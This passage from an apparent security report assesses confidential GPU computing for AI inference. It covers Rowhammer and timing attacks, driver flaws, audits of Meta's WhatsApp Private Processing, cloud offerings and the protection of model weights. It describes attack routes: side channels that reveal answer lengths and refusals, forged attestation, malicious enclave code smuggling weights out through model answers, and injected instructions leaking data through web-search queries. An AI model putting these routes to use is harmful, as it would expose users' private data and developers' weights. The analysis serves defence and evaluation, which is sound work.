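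All four vulnerable cards use GDDR6 memory, whereas the H100 and B200 use HBM. GPUHammer produced no bit flips on an A100, and GPUThor produced none on an A30. Both data-centre GPUs use older forms of HBM. The H100's HBM3 and the B200's HBM3e also have error correction inside the memory chips. Neither study demonstrated bit flips on an H100 or B200.

These results are encouraging, but they do not prove that HBM is immune. Lin and colleagues suggest that the A30 may have a different built-in defence that needs a more sophisticated attack, and they cite earlier laboratory work on Rowhammer in HBM2 chips. They also expect that error correction inside the chips would hide single flips but could fail against several at once. The Next Web repeats a report that the attack might work on the A100, but the paper says only that the A100's newer safeguards would not stop an attacker who could cause triple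 flips. Nobody in these studies caused triple flips on an A100.

The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell supports confidential mode but needs to be assessed separately, because GPUThor's published list of tested cards includes none with GDDR7, the memory it uses. It also encrypts its external memory, so a flipped bit of ciphertext should decrypt to garbage that the attacker cannot easily choose. The encryption would make a takeover harder, but the flipped bit might still corrupt the model.

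Confidential mode adds a more useful barrier, because Rowhammer requires the attacker to run a program on the GPU. One virtual machine has the whole GPU, and the host cannot submit work to it. A hospital that sends only text can't submit its own GPU programs either. The remaining danger is hostile code inside the enclave, such as a compromised software library. That code could probably read the plaintext prompts without Rowhammer. The Rowhammer risk becomes serious if the company lets its customers run their own GPU programs in a shared virtual machine.

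According to OSG (2026), a research-computing network, NVIDIA recommended in its August 2026 notice about GPUThor that users use ECC and the IOMMU together, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and choose data-centre GPUs where security matters more. A driver update alone does not fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

### A flaw in the GPU driver

GPUBreach also found a flaw in NVIDIA's driver. A malformed message in the driver's queue from the GSP could make the driver access memory outside the intended area. The researchers used their control of the GPU to exploit this flaw and take over the CPU's operating system.

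In confidential mode, that driver runs inside the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues found the queue's headers and pointers unencrypted in shared memory, where the host can access them. A hostile host might therefore be able to trigger a similar flaw without attacking the GPU first. No one has demonstrated this, and the encryption of the messages' contents would make it harder, but the possibility is a good reason to install driver fixes quickly.

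NVIDIA announces such fixes in its security bulletins. After each one, the company should raise the minimum driver version in its attestation policy.

### Timing and traffic

Another customer on the same server may be able to learn something without running code on the victim's GPU. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, ran a language model on one GPU and a spying program on another. The program repeatedly timed its reads from the CPU's memory. The reads slowed down when the model's GPU was writing to that memory, because both GPUs' traffic passed through the same memory controller.

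The length of each slow period correlated with the length of the model's answer at 0.99. Some models reply much more briefly when they refuse a request, and for those models the program could also identify refusals with up to 95.5% accuracy. In a medical service, answer lengths alone could hint at which patients have long records.

The attack works only if the model keeps sending data to CPU memory throughout its answer, as it does when it doesn't fit on the GPU. A typical vLLM service that moved its caches in short bursts leaked too little to be useful. The attack also failed on about a third of newly started victim programs.

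Song and colleagues used workstation and RTX PRO cards and did not set out to test confidential mode, so its effect on the attack is hard to predict. The signal depended mainly on how many different memory pages the victim wrote to, and less on the transfer speed. A bounce buffer might therefore hide the pattern if it is small enough to keep reusing a few pages. The simplest defence they tested is to put customers on GPUs connected to different memory controllers. A customer can ask for this by renting all the GPUs attached to one of the server's processors.

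The host can see more because it can watch the bounce buffer directly. Besides observing the command headers and timing leaks on the H100, it may be able to count transfers. The GPU returns new tokens to the CPU after every decode step, so 256 steps for one user suggest an answer of about 256 tokens. With many users in a batch, one transfer can carry a token for each of them, so the count reveals much less. This is an inference from how serving programs work, and no study cited here measured it in confidential mode. A service that has to hide answer lengths could pad its answers to a few standard sizes.

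Gu and colleagues also cite work on attacks that use electromagnetic signals, GPU caches or code injected into GPU programs. Most of these attacks assume that the attacker and the victim share a GPU. Confidential mode prevents virtual machines from sharing a GPU, but an attacker who has broken into the victim's virtual machine could still use these attacks.

### What each kind of attacker can do

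None of the studies discussed here broke the GPU's own protections on an H100 or B200 in confidential mode. TEE.fail defeated GPU attestation through the CPU, and the Rowhammer and timing attacks used other GPU models. This is evidence that the protections work, but it is weaker than it would be for an open design, because the firmware is closed and few outsiders have examined it.

In the table, a remote intruder has no control over the host. An intruder who breaks into the hypervisor is equivalent to a cloud administrator. The technician is assumed to control the host's software, either directly or through an accomplice.

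| Attacker | What holds | What fails or may fail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Isolation of the virtual machine and GPU from the network | Flawed serving software inside the enclave; attested TLS if its private key leaks | Formal analysis and a published vulnerability for TLS; no GPU attack shown |
| Cloud administrator | The H100's memory firewall and the contents of the PCIe traffic that researchers could inspect | SEV-SNP on processors without the relevant fixes; TDX if its software is out of date; secrecy of timing and traffic volume | Working attacks on AMD by XCA and *SKYFALL*; tests of one H100 server by Gu and colleagues |
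| Technician with brief access | Encrypted PCIe traffic; HBM inside the GPU package | CPU memory and attestation, and with them the model key and prompts; possibly unencrypted NVLink on Hopper | TEE.fail and DDRop, both demonstrated on DDR5 servers; no published NVLink interception |
| State-level laboratory | Nothing that a customer should rely on | Everything a technician can reach; possibly HBM and the keys inside the chip | No public demonstration on an H100 or B200; NVIDIA excludes attacks that open the chip |

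## Judging a service that runs on confidential GPUs

The developer of the software inside an enclave can read prompts without using any of the attacks in the previous section, because a program that logs prompts can still pass attestation. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the medical company is unable to read its patients' files just because the service runs on a confidential GPU.

Many AI providers ask customers to rely on a contract. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) points out that a promise of "zero data retention" gives customers no evidence that the software complies. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list. Confidential computing can supply better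 evidence than a contract, but only if outsiders can find out what software the enclave is running.

### Where prompts can leak

A prompt can leak before it reaches the confidential virtual machine. Web services often decrypt customers' connections at a load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among servers. If the load balancer is outside the confidential virtual machine, the operator can read every prompt that passes through it. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* therefore requires everything that can access plaintext prompts, answers, caches or request metadata to be inside the attested boundary.

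Prompts can leak from inside the enclave through logs, crash reports or an administrator's login. NVIDIA makes the application's developer responsible for logging and data retention, so a customer has to examine the application as well as the chip.

### What closes the gap

The first requirement is encryption that ends inside the confidential virtual machine (the enclave). The customer's software checks the attestation report, encrypts the prompt for that enclave, and sends nothing if the check fails. Google published open-source tools for this in June 2026. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes them as protecting prompts from the customer's device to the enclave and answers on the way back.

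The customer also needs to know which program the report's measurements belong to. Published source code alone is not enough, because compiling the same code twice can produce different files, for example when the compiler records the time. A reproducible build removes such differences. If the company publishes only the compiled program, researchers can still reverse-engineer it, but this is much slower than reading source code.

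Some companies will not publish their code. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running the audit inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the results to the hash of the secret code. The customer can check the statement without seeing the code but has to trust the audit's tests. An automated scan for known flaws could easily miss a leak that someone hid on purpose.

Services change often, and a dishonest provider could give one hospital a special version. A public log makes this risky because the customer's software accepts only measurements that appear in the log. The provider would have to log the special version, where anyone could find it. An entry shows that the provider registered a program, but somebody still has to examine the program to learn whether it is safe.

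Finally, production machines should have no administrator login. Engineers still need to diagnose faults, so the provider has to give them tools with more limited access and include those tools in the measured software.

### Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp

Meta uses all of these measures to some extent. Its service runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100s, and it summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests replies. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, the service also runs WhatsApp's private AI chats.

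Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated in October 2026) describes how a phone connects to the service. The phone first obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it is running WhatsApp but doesn't identify the user. It then connects through a relay run by the network company Fastly, which hides the user's IP address while Meta picks a server, making it hard for Meta to send a particular person to a compromised machine. For some features, the phone then connects directly, and Meta may see the address. Before sending any messages, the phone checks the AMD report and a signature from Cloudflare, the network company that keeps the log of approved software.

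Nobody can log in to the production virtual machines. Text logs can leave the machines only if they match approved patterns, and the filter that checks them is part of the measured software. Meta exports numerical counters without this filter because it considers them free of user data.

Two security firms audited the service before its launch. At Trail of Bits, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, reported 28 problems, eight of them of high severity:

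| Problem | What an insider could have done | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine did not check the GPU's attestation report | Attached a device that imitated a confidential GPU and recorded the data | Fixed |
| The virtual machine loaded settings that the CPU had not measured | Made it run malicious code while the report stayed valid | Fixed |
| The host supplied unmeasured descriptions of the hardware | Invented a device with access to private memory | Fixed |
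| Phones accepted entries from any of Meta's logs | Registered malicious software in a test log that nobody watched | Fixed |
| Reports contained no fresh random number | Stolen an enclave's keys once and reused its report indefinitely | Fixed |
| Phones believed the firmware version stated in the report | Passed off old, vulnerable firmware as new | Fixed |
| Phones did not check that the processor belonged to Meta | Used a processor whose signing key they had extracted elsewhere | Partly fixed |
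| Outsiders could not reproduce the software | Hidden malicious code that did not appear in the published source | Partly fixed |

A buyer can learn the most from the first problem. Meta had switched on confidential mode, so it could truthfully have said that it used confidential GPUs, but nothing checked that the device was a confidential GPU. The virtual machine now checks the GPUs before the service starts. The user's phone relies on the measured software to have done this and does not check the GPUs itself. The service in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) works the same way. This is reasonable as long as someone has confirmed that the software does not start if the check fails.

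Such failures can go unnoticed. When Trail of Bits altered a file that the virtual machine was supposed to verify, the check printed an error and the service started anyway. Meta fixed this too. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) says that the developers would have found many of the problems if they had tested what happens when a component misbehaves.

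Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four. The other eight were of low or informational severity. One of them left the length of an answer visible, which could reveal a little about the messages.

*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues at NCC Group, 2025) reports 21 problems found during 115 person-days of reviewing the service. Meta fixed 16 of them. One problem had let the host give the virtual machine extra network connections, through which messages could have leaked. Another had let Meta run old software with known flaws indefinitely.

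### What WhatsApp users still have to trust

Users can export a record of what their phone sent, together with the attestation report and Cloudflare's signature. This feature is off by default, and few people could interpret the record. In practice, users depend on researchers to examine the software and on the WhatsApp app to reject bad servers. Meta writes the app and does not publish its source code. Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users must trust Meta not to put malicious behaviour in the closed-source parts and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly.

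Meta offers its server programs to "eligible researchers" but keeps the models and system prompts private, logging only their hashes. It may delay releasing a program, typically for up to 90 days, if the program contains a security fix that other companies have not yet announced. In 2025, software for the virtual machines expired after three weeks. Outsiders might therefore see a version only after Meta had stopped using it, when it could help them expose a past leak but not prevent it.

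The log has a weakness of its own. Hess and colleagues found that Cloudflare signed each entry separately, so it could show two researchers different histories. They recommended linking the entries:

new digest = hash(previous digest, new entry)

This change would let two researchers check that they had seen the same history by comparing their latest digests instead of every entry. Meta's 2026 white paper still describes "a simple log maintained by a third party", so the weakness probably remains. It is less worrying than the lack of reproducible builds, because exploiting it would take cooperation between two companies with a lot to lose.

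Some data also leaves the enclave by design. When a question needs current information, the model writes up to five search queries of at most 100 characters each and sends them in plaintext to Meta, which forwards them to a search company. Meta does not attach the user's identity, shows the queries to the user, and lets the user turn web search off. But a query could contain a name or a medical condition from the conversation. When web search is on, this contradicts the white paper's threat table, which states that hostile instructions hidden in a message cannot expose data to outsiders because features share nothing with anyone else.

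*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* suggests supervising this kind of traffic by keeping an attested ledger of what leaves the enclave. In a test, the requests that an outside server received matched those declared to the user. The ledger would let users detect an unwanted disclosure, but only after it had happened.

The audits covered message summaries, so they are not evidence about web search. They also excluded the firmware and drivers from AMD and NVIDIA. Bakos Lang and colleagues judged hardware attacks infeasible as long as the log identified Meta's processors. TEE.fail and DDRop have since weakened that judgement, even for registered servers.

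Even so, Meta has given outsiders much more to examine than most providers do. The audits are good evidence that it did not design the service to collect messages, since neither team found any sign that Meta could read or keep them on the server. They are weaker evidence about the software running today, which has changed considerably since 2025.

### Google Cloud and Apple

A cloud provider sells the machine and leaves the application to the customer. In June 2026 Google made H100s generally available in Confidential Space, a service in which several organisations can combine data without showing it to one another or to Google. Customers can have Intel's Trust Authority check the environment before they release any keys, so they don't have to rely on Google's own check.

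These checks protect the medical company from Google, but they protect the hospitals from the medical company only if the hospitals can also check the application.

Customers also depend on any software the cloud provider puts in the virtual machine. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), by Stanford's Hazy Research group, which used confidential H100s on Microsoft's Azure, states that customers are protected from the provider only if the virtual machine's code is open or they use their own virtualisation software. The group assumed this condition was met in the rest of its work, but a buyer needs to confirm it.

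Google also offers confidential machines with RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs in preview. Its announcement says they use AMD SEV but does not mention the SNP extension, so a buyer should ask whether SNP is enabled. The announcement quotes several satisfied customers but cites no outside audit.

Apple's service on Google Cloud provides many of the missing safeguards. Apple promised to publish all the programs, including the host's, and to let researchers test live machines. It also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google server in the service. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so a signing key stolen from one vendor's chip should not be enough to impersonate a server.

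This is the most convincing answer so far to attacks such as TEE.fail, but it was not yet fully in place when Apple announced it in June 2026. Apple planned to phase in the protections over the summer and publish a full security guide later in the year. Apple's statement is not an independent audit, and users have to rely on Apple's devices to enforce the checks.

### Cohere and Anthropic

Cohere's *Security Model* lists four parties that could see a request on an ordinary hosted service: the infrastructure provider, the software that serves the model, the model's owner and the company operating the service. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish the serving software for Model Vault. Until it does, a customer can confirm that the same program is running each day but cannot tell whether it keeps prompts. An independent audit of the exact version in use would help in the meantime.

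Anthropic is at an earlier stage. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* says it is researching and building technology to make users' trust "cryptographically guaranteed". The design Anthropic published with Pattern Labs is useful for judging other services, but it does not show that Claude, Anthropic's model, runs this way. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027, but a customer who needs the protection now cannot rely on that forecast.

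### Protecting model weights from theft

Confidential GPUs also help developers protect their model weights. An intruder who takes over the host cannot copy the weights from memory, or get the key to them without passing attestation. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a setup in which the developer checks the enclave before releasing the key, and the user checks it before sending data.

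This matters most when developers rent computers from other companies. According to 新浪网, NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal is meant for developers of leading models who rent this way.

A confidential GPU does not stop a thief from copying a model through distillation, which means sending it many prompts as an ordinary customer and training an imitation on the answers. Confidential computing may even make this harder to detect, because the company can no longer read the prompts to look for suspicious patterns. It would have to run the detection software inside the enclave and export only a warning, and customers would want to inspect that software.

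Malicious software inside the enclave could also send out the weights by hiding them in the model's answers. At 4,000 tokens per second and about four bytes per token, a server sends out 16 KB of text per second. Sending the medical company's 70 GB of weights this way would take about 51 days if they replaced every answer, which customers would notice at once, and almost 14 years if they took up only 1% of the text. An unrestricted network connection could carry the same data in minutes, so limits on outgoing traffic are an important addition to the enclave.

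The developer's own staff are a further risk. Unencrypted copies of the weights may remain on training servers or in backups. An employee who can change the key-release policy could approve a program that leaks the weights. NVIDIA's guide separates some of these duties. For example, the application's developer should not hold the model owner's keys or unencrypted weights. Requiring two people to approve each policy change would reduce the risk further, because one bribed or hacked employee could not change the policy alone.

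SL5, the highest level in RAND's guidance on securing model weights, is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* calls decryption inside the enclave an important step towards SL5. But RAND also requires physical protection, which confidential computing does not provide. A developer following RAND's advice therefore needs guarded buildings, few copies of the weights and strict limits on staff access, as well as confidential GPUs.

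### Verifying claims about how an AI is used

Attestation could also help people check a provider's claims about its model. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) considers a provider that secretly changes a model's answers while the model is running, for example by making some words more likely. Outsiders generally cannot identify the cause from the answers alone. The paper proposes that the enclave attest to the weights, the serving code and the rules for choosing words, and that the provider log every change for auditors.

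*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also covers individual answers. The enclave signs a hash of the model, the instructions, the private inputs and the answer. If someone later substitutes another model or input, the signature no longer matches. A regulator could check that an approved model produced a particular answer without seeing the private inputs.

The main obstacle is that the provider being checked may own the hardware. Confidential computing was designed for a customer who distrusts the operator, but here the operator has a motive to cheat and unlimited, unsupervised physical access to the server. It could use a memory interposer to forge the attestation report. A regulator would need sealed or independently guarded machines, or evidence from a second source.

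A valid report also covers only the machines that the provider chooses to show, so it cannot rule out that the provider is running another model elsewhere. The hash identifies a model but doesn't show that it is fair or safe, so auditors still have to test it. For now, these proposals are better suited to a provider that wants to prove an honest claim than to one that a regulator expects to cheat.

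### Questions to put to a provider

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Where does the encryption of my prompt end? | A list of every component that sees plaintext, and client code that encrypts for a key inside the attested enclave |
| Who checks the CPU and the GPU, and what happens if a check fails? | The checking code, and a demonstration that the service refuses to run with a GPU in the wrong mode |
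| How do I know what the measured program does? | Source code with a reproducible build, or an independent audit of the same version |
| Could you give me a different version from everyone else? | A public log with linked entries, which my software checks and outsiders monitor |
| What can leave the enclave? | The measured rules for logs, crash reports, web searches and other network traffic |
| Which machines can receive my data, and who guards them? | A register of processors that my software enforces, and an outside inspection of the data centre |
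| Who can approve new software or release the model key? | A rule requiring at least two people, and a record of past changes |
| What did the last audit leave out? | The full report, with its date, scope and unresolved problems |
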